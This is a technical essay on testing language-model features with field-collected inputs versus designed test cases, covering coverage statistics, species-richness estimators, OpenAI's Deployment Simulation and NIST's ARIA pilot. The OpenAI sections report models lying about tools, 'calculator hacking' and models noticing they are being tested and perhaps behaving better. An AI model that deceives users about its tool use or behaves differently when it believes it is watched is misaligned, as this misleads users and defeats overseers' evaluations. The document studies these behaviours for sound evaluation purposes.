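### Replaying a conversation on a new model

Suppose the participant had typed the complaint, "I don't have an oven", into the feature, and the feature had then suggested an omelette. When the developer replays this conversation with a newer model, that model may suggest an omelette straight away. The recorded complaint then makes little sense as the next message, and the model's reply to it isn't worth grading.

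One solution is to give the new model the recorded conversation up to that message, including the old model's suggestion of a baked dish, and grade only its next reply. All the user's words are then real, and the test shows whether the new model can recover from a bad start, though it might never have made that mistake itself.

The developer can instead send only the first message and judge the reply by the criterion for the whole task. This shows whether the new model avoids the problem, but not what would have happened later. It makes sense to run both tests and report them separately. If the later turns matter, the participant can continue the conversation with the new model. A tester or another language model could play the participant, but the new messages would not be field inputs.

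Leaving out conversations with follow-ups would be simpler, but these made up 61.5% of the conversations that Ojewale and colleagues analysed, and the failure rates imply that they contained about four-fifths of the failures.

### Retiring and replacing cases

Test cases go out of date when the product or its users change. If the team adds a setting for kitchen equipment, the spinach participant would presumably select "no oven". The tester can add that selection to the attached context and require a passing answer to respect it, but should label the case as edited because nobody sent that exact input.

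When people stop using the feature for something, the tester can set the weight of those cases to zero but keep them, since the use may return. The tester needs to delete a case if the feature no longer accepts that kind of input, or if nobody can say what a correct answer would be any longer. The tester must also delete a participant's cases if they withdraw consent.

Cases that every model passes are worth keeping, even though they don't help compare models and Kelly and colleagues recommend continually refreshing tests like theirs as models improve. Easy requests are part of real use, so removing them would make the estimated failure rate too high. They can also reveal when an update has broken something that used to work. A team can run them less often and still count them in the estimate.

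New cases should come from new rounds of field collection that include at least some new participants. Once developers have studied a held-out failure to fix it, that participant's cases should move to the development set, and cases from a new participant should replace them in the held-out set.

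## Measuring how much coverage field inputs add

Suppose the 40-person study planned earlier has collected its 504 inputs for the recipe feature, and coders have sorted them into 90 types. Of these, 30 occur only once and 15 occur twice. The developers had already written 200 test cases covering 50 types, 35 of which also appear in the field inputs. The field study therefore adds 55 types and misses 15, bringing the number of known types to 105. All numbers in this example are invented.

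### Types, uses and failures

Type coverage is the share of known input types that a test set contains. The developers' set contains 50 of the 105 known types (48%), and the field set contains 90 (86%). By this measure, the field study looks very successful, because adding its inputs to the developers' set more than doubles the number of types the developers can test.

Usage-weighted coverage is the share of real-use inputs whose type appears in the test set. If the 35 shared types account for 400 of the 504 field inputs, the developers' set covers 79% of use. The 55 new types, most of them rare, make up the other 21%.

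Failure coverage is the share of failures in use that involve input types the test set contains. Suppose the feature fails on 32 of the 400 field inputs whose types are also in the developers' test set (8%) and on 26 of the other 104 (25%). The test set's failure coverage is then 32 of 58, or 55%, and the remaining 45% of failures are in types it lacks.

So the developers had covered fewer than half of the types, about four-fifths of the use and just over half of the failures. Which figure matters most depends on the decision. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten defects in an obscure settings menu threaten fewer users than one defect on the sign-in screen. Type coverage gives the menu ten times the weight. It is still useful to a developer looking for new things to test, but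 a team deciding whether to release the feature should look at use and failures.

The developers may have missed more than 55% of the failures, because a test set can include the right type of input without including a case that fails. For example, their case about using up leftovers may have a bright, tidy photo that the model reads easily, while the model fails on a participant's photo of the same type. They may well have missed some of the other 32 failures too.

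### How finely to sort the inputs

All these figures depend on how finely the coders sort. If they put every input in one type, any test set has perfect coverage. If they treat every input as its own type, the developers' set covers nothing, since nobody will have written exactly the same message about exactly the same fridge. The recipe inputs might come out like this:

| How the coders sort | Field types | Types seen once | Use covered by the developers' set |
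|---|---|---|---|
| By task ("use up an ingredient") | 25 | 3 | 96% |
| By task and difficulty ("…that is hard to see in the photo") | 90 | 30 | 79% |
| By task, difficulty and ingredient | 260 | 170 | 38% |

A team could pick the bottom row to get money for a field study, or the top row to avoid doing one. Testers should therefore decide on the sorting rule before they compare the sets, and report the results for at least one coarser and one finer version of the rule.

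Inputs of the same type are supposed to make the same demand on the feature, so they should mostly succeed or fail together. Testers can check this on the failures they have. If the feature handles hard-to-see spinach but not hard-to-see fish, the type is too broad. If it does equally well on spinach and chard, splitting them into two types adds no information. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) reviews older experiments in which testers who took inputs from every category found only slightly more errors than testers who picked inputs at random. Later work found that the benefit varied with the categories' error rates. Sorting inputs by ingredient is probably a waste of time if the ingredient doesn't affect whether the feature fails.

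Sorting errors matter most for rare types. If a coder misreads one spinach photo and invents a type for it, that type will occur once. Biologists have the same problem when they identify microbes from DNA. Chiu and Chao note in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (2016) that types seen once can make up more than 60% of a sample because of misread sequences. They estimate the true number of types seen once from how many types occur two, three and four times. In a study of 504 inputs those counts would be small and noisy, so it makes more sense to have someone recheck the 30 inputs by hand.

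At least two coders should sort the inputs into types independently. They will name their types differently, so the tester should compare which pairs of inputs each coder put in the same type. Suppose one coder puts 5,000 pairs in the same type, the other puts 6,000, and 4,000 pairs are on both lists. Of the 7,000 pairs that at least one coder matched, they agree on 57%. The tester shouldn't count pairs that neither coder matched, because nearly all pairs are unrelated and counting them would make agreement look excellent even between careless coders. With agreement as low as 57%, the tester should calculate coverage separately from each coder's types and report both results.

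Coders also need to sort the developers' cases and the field inputs in one mixed pile, without knowing which is which. If they sort the two sets separately, they may give the same type two names, which would exaggerate what the field study added.

Software can do the sorting when there are too many inputs to read. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, compared automatic methods of generating tests for chatbots and in-car assistants. They pooled the failures from all the methods and grouped them once by similarity of wording, choosing the number of groups with a score that rewards tight, well-separated groups. Methods that searched for variety found fewer failures than methods that searched only for failures, but covered more of the groups.

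Inputs with similar wording can make different demands, though. Software would probably put "something quick with the spinach" and "something quick without the spinach" in the same group. A tester who uses software to group inputs should try several numbers of groups and more than one measure of similarity. If the developers' coverage of use stays near 79% throughout, the figure is fairly robust.

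### The chance that the next input is of a new type

The 79% figure is a simple proportion, like a poll result, because the developers chose their types before anyone saw the field inputs. Scoring the field set the same way would always give 100%, because it contains every type in its own sample. The tester needs to know how well the field set covers future inputs.

Imagine that one more input comes in, making 505. If the order of arrival doesn't matter, the newest input is no different from the rest and could equally well have been any of the 505. It belongs to a new type exactly when its type occurs once among the 505. The chance that it is new is therefore the number of types that occur once, divided by 505. One extra input will hardly change that number, so the tester can use the sample already in hand:

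chance of a new type ≈ *f*₁/*n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of types seen once and *n* is the number of inputs. In the example this is 30/504, or about 6%, so the field set covers roughly 94% of use. If the coders had sorted by task alone the chance would be 0.6%, and if they had also sorted by ingredient it would be 34%.

This is the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. Ecologists use it to estimate how much of a forest's wildlife their traps have missed. In *STADS*, Böhme brought it to software testing by treating a test run as a survey of species, where a species might be a route through the program's code. The tests come from a fuzzer, a program that runs software on millions of random inputs. After 12 hours on an image-reading library, a fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 routes had occurred exactly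 once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new route was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was below 1 in a million.

Böhme shows that the time since the last new type appeared is a poor alternative guide, because in the fuzzing run the estimate based on it could change by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds. Similarly, a tester can learn very little from a single day with no new types.

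The estimator is good enough for hundreds of inputs, if they are independent. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, cite a result that its bias in either direction is at most 2/(*n* + 1), which is 0.4 percentage points for the 504 inputs here. Estimates from individual samples vary more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case mean squared error of about 0.62/*n*, which means a typical error of up to 3.5 points. Lee and Böhme also built a program that searches for better estimators, and those it found had about 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error. That would reduce the typical error by only about a tenth, which is probably not worth the trouble in a small field study.

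Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose deciding when to release software using the same fraction, calculated from users' encounters with defects instead of a fuzzer's inputs. They call it a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user meets a defect nobody has seen, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation of 25 encounters with 20 equally common defects, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. A team that wants to promise a maximum would need to add a margin for sampling error.

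The same argument gives the coverage of both sets together. If the developers lacked 27 of the 30 types seen once, about 27/504, or 5%, of uses would be of types in neither set. The argument also works for failures. If the feature failed on 10 of the 30 inputs, all of types the developers lacked, about 10/504 of future uses would be failures of a type the field set doesn't contain. The overall failure rate is 58/504, so these would make up 10/58, or 17%, of failures.

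| | Developers' set | Field set | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type coverage (of 105 known types) | 48% | 86% | 100% |
| Usage-weighted coverage | 79% | 94% | 95% |
| Failure coverage | 55% | 83% | 83% |

Testers have to do this count before they remove repeated requests from the test set. If they keep only one example of each type, every type occurs once and the formula predicts that every future input will be of a new type. When the participant sent the same photo three times in one evening, the three attempts should count as one input because they were not separate occasions. A repeat of the request the next day counts again.

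For the same reason, testers can't use the formula on the developers' set. People who write test cases avoid repeating themselves, so a type that occurs once in their set may be users' most common request.

### How many types there are

Types seen once and twice also give a rough idea of how many types the field study missed. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, give a short derivation. Suppose each type turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size, and the actual number of appearances varies at random around λ according to the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Then the number of types seen once, divided by the number never seen (*f*₀), should be about λ. The number seen twice (*f*₂), divided by the number seen once, should be about λ/2. Doubling the second ratio gives the first:

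*f*₁/*f*₀ ≈ 2*f*₂/*f*₁, so *f*₀ ≈ *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

Ecologists use the Chao1 estimator to estimate how many types a sample has missed. It squares the number of types seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. With 30 types seen once and 15 seen twice, it gives 30²/(2 × 15) = 30 missing types. Adding the 90 observed types gives an estimated total of 120.

In reality some types are much rarer than others, so Chao1 gives a minimum. The tester can therefore say only that at least about 120 types exist, because hundreds more could each turn up once a year without appearing in these counts. Schmitz and Rahmann found that simple methods based on types seen once tended to underestimate the total when frequencies varied widely and the sample was small. Field studies of a language-model feature will usually meet both conditions.

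There may not even be a fixed total. *PROBE* (2026) counted the distinct findings that AI coding agents reported when they repeatedly looked for bugs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the first five runs produced 5,689 findings, and five more raised this to 7,472. If every finding had been equally likely to come up in each run, the total would have been only slightly larger than the number already found. Instead, the agents kept reporting the same common findings along with new, rare ones. Recipe requests may well follow the same pattern.

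Predicting how many types a somewhat longer study would find is safer. By a formula from ecology that Böhme gives, another 504 inputs in the example would add about 19 types, or one for every 27 inputs. The usual rule is not to predict beyond twice the present sample size. A team can compare this rate with the number of failures found in new types so far. The 55 types that the developers lacked contained 26 failures, but the next 19 will be rarer and will probably account for fewer failures in use.

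Capture-recapture is another way to estimate the total, based on the overlap between two sets. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If marked and unmarked fish are equally easy to catch, the share of marked fish in the second catch is about the same as in the lake. Here the developers have "marked" 50 types, and 35 of the 90 field types carry the mark. If *N* is the total number of types, then

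35/90 ≈ 50/*N*, so *N* ≈ 50 × 90/35 ≈ 129.

That would leave 24 types in neither set. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that software engineers have long used this method with people who inspect the same code independently.

Developers and participants don't find request types independently. Both are likely to include common requests, and both tend to miss unusual ones, such as cooking during a power cut. This increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. If 25 types had overlapped instead of 35, the estimate would have been 180. Developers can also invent requests that nobody makes, which makes the estimate too large. If five of the 15 types found only in the developers' set never occur in real use, the estimate drops to 45 × 90/35, or about 116.

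Chao1 estimated 120 types and capture-recapture estimated 129. Both methods underestimate the total when some types are much harder to find than others, so the two estimates can be close and still be far too low.

### When many inputs come from one person

The 505 inputs came from 40 people, who sent about a dozen each, so they are not interchangeable in the way the derivation of *f*₁/*n* assumed. If one participant keeps kosher and asks about it nine times, that type of input looks common even though the other 39 people never mention it. The 6% estimate is therefore reasonable for one more input from the same 40 people, but too low for an input from somebody new.

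To estimate coverage for new users, the tester should count people instead of inputs. Suppose 42 types each came from only one person. These include the 30 types that occur once and 12 that one person sent repeatedly. If these 42 types account for 78 of the 504 inputs, then about 15% of a new user's inputs would be of types missing from the study. The reasoning is the same as before, except that a person is added to the study instead of a single input. The field set then covers 85% of a new user's requests instead of 94%, which reduces its lead over the developers' 79% by more than half.

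Chao1 has a version for this too, called Chao2, which uses the number of types that exactly one person sent and the number that exactly two people sent. If these are 42 and 14, the estimate is 90 + 42²/28, or 153 types instead of 120.

The difference between 120 and 153 is a useful warning. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose checking estimators by changing the size of the unit they count, such as 15 or 60 minutes of fuzzing, which in theory shouldn't affect the result much. A tester can do the same by counting single inputs, then days, then people. If the estimate rises at each step, the inputs within a day or from one person are too alike to count separately. For a feature meant for the public, the estimate based on people is the one to report.

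The sampling plan's design effect of 2.16 also widens the 95% margin of error for the 79% to about five percentage points either way.

Other failures of the assumptions are harder to see in the data. Böhme stresses that such estimates cover only what the sampling method can reach. Some of his fuzzing runs seemed to be running out of new routes until the fuzzer hit a value that opened up a new part of the program. Likewise, a study run in March could seem nearly complete but miss December requests, such as how to cook a goose for 12.

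### Rare inputs and failures nobody saw

If an input type occurs once in 1,000 uses, the chance that the study's 504 inputs don't include it is 0.999^504, or about 60%, assuming the inputs are independent. A 95% chance of finding it would require about 3,000 inputs. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the approximation e^(−*n*/*K*) for the chance that *n* inputs miss a type that occurs once in *K* uses, and warns that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones.

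A field study is better at finding some rare inputs than at finding a particular one. If 100 types of input each occur once in 1,000 uses, together they make up 10% of use, and the study should find about 40 of them. A team worried about a specific rare input, such as a photo of a poisonous mushroom, should write its own test case for it.

For a failure that never occurred in the sample, the tester can use the 3/*n* limit mentioned earlier. By the same approximation, the chance of seeing no failures at a failure rate of *p* is about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use this rule of three for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. If none of the 504 recipes ignored a saved allergy, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 1.3% after adjusting for several inputs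 per person. At 10,000 recipes a day, even a 0.6% rate would mean that 60 people a day get a recipe that might make them ill.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of a report of zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If graders notice only half of the recipes that ignore an allergy, the limit doubles to 3/(0.5 × 504), or 1.2%. Testers can measure the share that graders notice by adding a few known failures to the recipes they grade.

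The rule also applies to the 15 types that only the developers had. None of the 504 field inputs belonged to these types, so together they probably account for less than 0.6% of use, or 1.3% after the adjustment. That is a reason to give them little weight in an estimated failure rate, but not to delete them, since the mushroom may be among them.

### How to make a fair comparison

The example so far compares 504 field inputs with 200 written cases, which favours the field inputs. To compare sets of equal size, the tester can repeatedly draw 16 of the 40 participants at random and average the number of types across draws. Each draw gives about 200 inputs. Sorokin and colleagues did something similar with failures, redrawing equal-sized samples 20 times. If an average draw contained 60 types, the field set would lead by 60 types to 50, rather than 90 to 50.

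*On species richness and rarefaction* shows that ecologists can also compare samples that are equally complete, as measured by *f*₁/*n*, which answers a different question from comparing samples of equal size. Comparing equally complete samples won't work here because the formula doesn't apply to a designed test set.

For deciding what to buy, it is better to compare field inputs with written cases at equal cost. A field input is likely to cost more than a written case, because somebody has to recruit participants, pay them and remove private details. If the field study costs as much as writing 1,500 cases, the developers should write 1,500, perhaps with several people working separately. The writers mustn't see the field inputs first. The comparison should also include the cost of sorting and grading, which can easily exceed the cost of collecting the inputs.

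Everything after collection should be the same for both sets. The tester runs the same version of the model with the same settings and number of repeats, and the same graders judge all the outputs. Graders shouldn't know where an input came from, because someone who expects field inputs to be hard may look harder for failures. Typos and blurred photos will reveal the source of some inputs, so the tester should ask graders at the end to guess where each one came from. If the two sets are the same size and graders guess right far more than half the time, the tester can't treat the grading as blind. Written cases need a stated goal in the same format as the participants' goals, or graders will have less information for judging them.

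The tester then needs a separate field sample, preferably from new people, to score both sets against. For each set, the tester calculates the share of new inputs and the share of new failures that belong to types in the set. A stricter measure counts a failure as caught only if the set has a case of that type that also fails. This excludes cases like the developers' bright, tidy photo, which is of the right type but would never have revealed the problem. The tester can also check which set's failure rate, weighted by use, came closer to the rate in the new sample.

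Even this slightly favours the field set. If both field samples come from people who volunteered for an EMA study, neither will contain requests from people who never volunteer, so the developers get no credit for anticipating those requests. After release, a random sample from the production logs would be a better basis for comparison, at least for failures that graders can recognise without knowing the user's goal.

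Finally, the report should list the input types that appear in only one set, with the actual inputs and any failures. In the example, these are the 55 types found only in the field and the 15 found only by the developers. Several failures may have one cause, such as the model overlooking anything behind glass, so developers should group failures by cause after investigating them. If all 26 failures in the new types have the same cause, the field study has found one important problem, which a single well-chosen test case might also have found.

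## What comparisons on language models have found

Two organisations have tested recent language models on both realistic and designed inputs. OpenAI replayed conversations from its production logs. The US standards agency NIST gave people everyday tasks to carry out in a chat window and sent scripted prompts to the same applications. Neither ran an EMA study, and both comparisons are less fair than the one outlined above.

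### How OpenAI replays old conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for predicting how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use before the company releases it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and cut off each conversation just before the reply.
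2. Have the new model write that reply.
3. Run an automated audit to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the list of categories and the grading instructions, and count how often each category occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Only the next reply is new, so the simulation doesn't show how a user would respond to it. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

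Williams and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.4, and retrospectively to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying details and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover photos, which many features depend on.

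In this study, a reply counted as a failure if GPT-5 Thinking, the grader, put it in one of 20 categories. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or extremism, and most of the others are kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. No category covers whether the answer suited the user, so an honest recipe that the user couldn't cook would count as a success.

### Predicting which failures become more common

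OpenAI's usual tests include a set of challenging prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. If a new model does worse on these prompts than the previous one, it is natural to forecast that the misbehaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues could compare this forecast with Deployment Simulation in 27 cases, covering nine categories over three releases. The actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them.

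| Correct predictions of a rise or fall | Rate changed by 1.5 times or more | Rate changed less | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Simulation | 12 of 13 (92%) | 8 of 14 | 20 of 27 |
| Challenging prompts | 7 of 13 (54%) | 9 of 14 | 16 of 27 |

Deployment Simulation did much better on the large changes, but there were only 13 of them, and they were not independent because the same categories and models recur. On the smaller changes, neither method did much better than guessing.

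Extremism accounts for three of the six large changes that the challenging prompts predicted incorrectly. All the models passed every extremism prompt, so the set predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without extremism, Deployment Simulation predicted 9 of 10 large changes correctly, and the challenging prompts predicted 7 of 10. A test that every model passes can't predict a change, so these misses are a real weakness, but harder extremism prompts might have fixed it. Extremism was also rare in the logs, at no more than 4.6 in 100,000 replies, so in the earlier releases a handful of conversations may have determined whether the rate went up or down.

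### Predicting the rate itself

Williams and colleagues also compared predicted rates with actual rates for GPT-5.4. They included a forecast that each rate would be the same as for GPT-5.2.

| Deployment Simulation was closer than | Rate changed by 1.5 times or more | Rate changed less | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 4 of 4 categories | 2 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Assuming no change | 8 of 11 categories | 3 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

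The middle columns exaggerate the contrast with assuming no change. By definition, that forecast is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in categories where the rate changed that much, and by less in all the others. Nobody knows before the release which categories will change, so the fairer figure is 11 of 20, just over half. However, assuming no change gives no warning of a problem. The rate at which the model lied about its tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, and Deployment Simulation predicted 198. That warning might make up for several slightly worse forecasts in other categories.

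To convert scores on the challenging prompts into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. With only three points per line, the predicted rates could be far off. For example, GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 in 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. Part of the error in the predictions from the challenging prompts may therefore come from the conversion and not from the prompts.

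Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses before the release. They froze the final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts were not significantly better than assuming no change (p = 0.66). They did beat the estimates from challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they found and corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction reduced Deployment Simulation's lead from eight of the nine categories to six.

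Across all three releases, the forecasts were accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

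### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the replay doesn't match the conditions of the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the messages the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay. The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

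The previous model's conversations were a fairly good substitute for the next one's, which is encouraging for anyone who collects inputs for a later model. This result is also another reason to store everything the software attaches to an input. Privacy protection can add errors too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports that model's pre-release tests, suggests that removing identifying details may have caused the grader to report fabricated facts where there were none.

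The time of collection also matters. Williams and colleagues found that, in the typical category, weekly rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted its system prompts (the standing instructions to the model) during those weeks, so changes in what users asked may not fully explain the variation. Even so, researchers running a two-week field study could easily mistake an unusual fortnight for the normal rate.

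Checking forecasts after the release requires keeping the measuring procedure the same, which is difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the replay had improved, with a median error of 1.2 when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much since making its forecasts for GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly check them. A team that wants to learn from its forecasts should keep the old simulation and graders running until it has compared the forecasts with real use.

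### Calculator hacking

Deployment Simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. The one example so far is calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model opened its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched. A developer writing tests for dishonesty would be unlikely to think of this. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before the release.

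The researchers ran that audit when OpenAI already knew about the problem, so it is weaker evidence than a discovery before the release would have been. The behaviour was also fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new, which supports the researchers' prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. That threshold assumes that the audit detects any new kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and one known success is only weak support for that assumption.

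The method's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the underestimate mainly to the replay. Even if the method reveals a new failure in one release, it may badly underestimate how often that failure occurs in another.

### How often the model noticed a test

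Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured this detection in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a full conversation transcript and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it does what its developers intend) and for thoughts about how someone might oversee or grade it.

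| | Real use | Deployment Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be an evaluation when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Reasoning mentions oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The conventional tests included a mathematics competition, programming benchmarks and scenarios designed to tempt a model to cheat or scheme. They were separate from OpenAI's challenging prompts, which come from real conversations. The model seemed to recognise the conventional tests mostly from obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A developer's invented message about leftover spinach would have fewer such signs, so we can't infer from these results how often a model would recognise a designed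 test set for a recipe feature.

The real conversations that the model misclassified as evaluations mostly came from users who were trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments. In a field study, a model may also misclassify inputs that participants mark as "only curious", which is another reason to analyse them separately.

### Replaying the work of agents

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because it acts on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems during a test would also be risky. Williams and colleagues tried to solve both problems by having another language model simulate the response whenever the new model tried to use a tool. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

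To make the responses realistic, Williams and colleagues gave the second model the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then judged which record was real in pairs of one real and one simulated record. It wrongly chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also improved the judge's instructions during the work, but a stronger judge might still find differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

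Replaying GPT-5.4's records with GPT-5.4 produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. The replays used only records for which the complete code was available, so the method may work less well elsewhere. OpenAI reports that in a later simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It adds that models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations can show.

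Features that don't write code can also have this problem. If a recipe feature looks up what the local supermarket has in stock, the tester needs to save the stock list along with the photo, or the old and new models will be tested on different inputs.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outsiders have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

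With WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private logs. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, they were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance but not reliable enough to base a release on.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The correlation between rates on WildChat and rates in real use was 0.65. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate, which is accurate enough to tell a very rare failure from a common one but not to compare two similar models. Old messages can reveal new failures. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking showed up on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, although people had written the messages at least a year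 and a half before that model came out.

WildChat worked worst for failures involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about what a tool did. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider closest to agents' work, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. About 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Few people used ChatGPT as an agent in 2023, so WildChat has hardly any such inputs. More conversations from the same period wouldn't fix this, but newer ones might.

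Outside testers also can't see a model's full written reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Without it, the average error in the dishonesty-related categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. These averages are higher than the earlier ones partly because Sheahan and Carroll included more models.

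In a separate test, they sent 10,000 WildChat messages to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether anything was wrong with each reply. They compared the ranking of the models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order.

Invented inputs led to nearly the same ranking as real ones, which counts against the view that a test needs real inputs. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the rankings were so similar. Both methods may measure a general quality that makes a model better at everything, including avoiding the ordinary errors that also affect Petri's scores. If so, a team that is only choosing between models may not need field inputs. But two models with the same overall score can fail on different things, and a team that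 wants to repair a feature needs to know what they are.

### What forecasts can't show about discovery

The challenging prompts in OpenAI's comparison are also real messages from users, so the comparison doesn't show that realistic inputs reveal failures that designed tests miss. Williams and colleagues compared a random selection of real inputs with a selection of difficult ones. The random selection gave better forecasts, as expected from statistical theory. They did not compare either selection with inputs that developers had written.

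OpenAI built the challenging prompts to provoke failures and warns in both system cards that their error rates don't represent average use. Their poor forecasts of real use aren't evidence that they expose fewer failures, and they may well expose more for the same amount of grading. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the challenging prompts about hate, and 0.039% of its replies in real use fell in that category. Even allowing for differences in grading, a team looking for hateful replies to study would find them far faster by using the challenging prompts.

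Those examples would mostly show kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about, since it selected the prompts from past failures. A random sample might be better for finding unfamiliar kinds, and calculator hacking is some evidence for this. To test it, OpenAI could run the same automated audit on equal numbers of random messages, challenging prompts and messages written by its staff, then count the distinct kinds of misbehaviour in each, a count the paper does not report.

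The results also apply only partly to EMA. A team with a new recipe feature has no logs to replay. A grader who doesn't know the user's goal can usually recognise harassment, but not a recipe that ignores how much time the cook has. EMA avoids both problems but yields far fewer inputs. The 20 categories together made up at most about 1.4% of GPT-5.4's replies, so a study with 504 inputs would find at most about seven such failures. That is too few to forecast each category separately, though the failures could still be useful to a developer. A study that also counted unsuitable answers as failures would find many more.

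### NIST's ARIA pilot

In ARIA 0.1, the pilot of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme, NIST came closer to comparing people's inputs with designed ones on the same applications. Five organisations submitted seven applications, each for one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and planning trips (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

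Every application went through three levels of testing. The first was a short script, with three prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel, all published by NIST (2025). Red teamers then tried to make the application break its rules, for instance by recommending an ingredient the user had said they couldn't eat. Finally, field testers used it for an ordinary purpose, chatted for as long as they liked and filled in a questionnaire. Annotators judged 508 dialogues from all three levels.

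NIST converted the annotators' judgements and the testers' answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It published example scores for one application per task. The last column below averages only the five items that annotators scored at every level.

| Task | Script | Red teaming | Field testing | Field testing, shared items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
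| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

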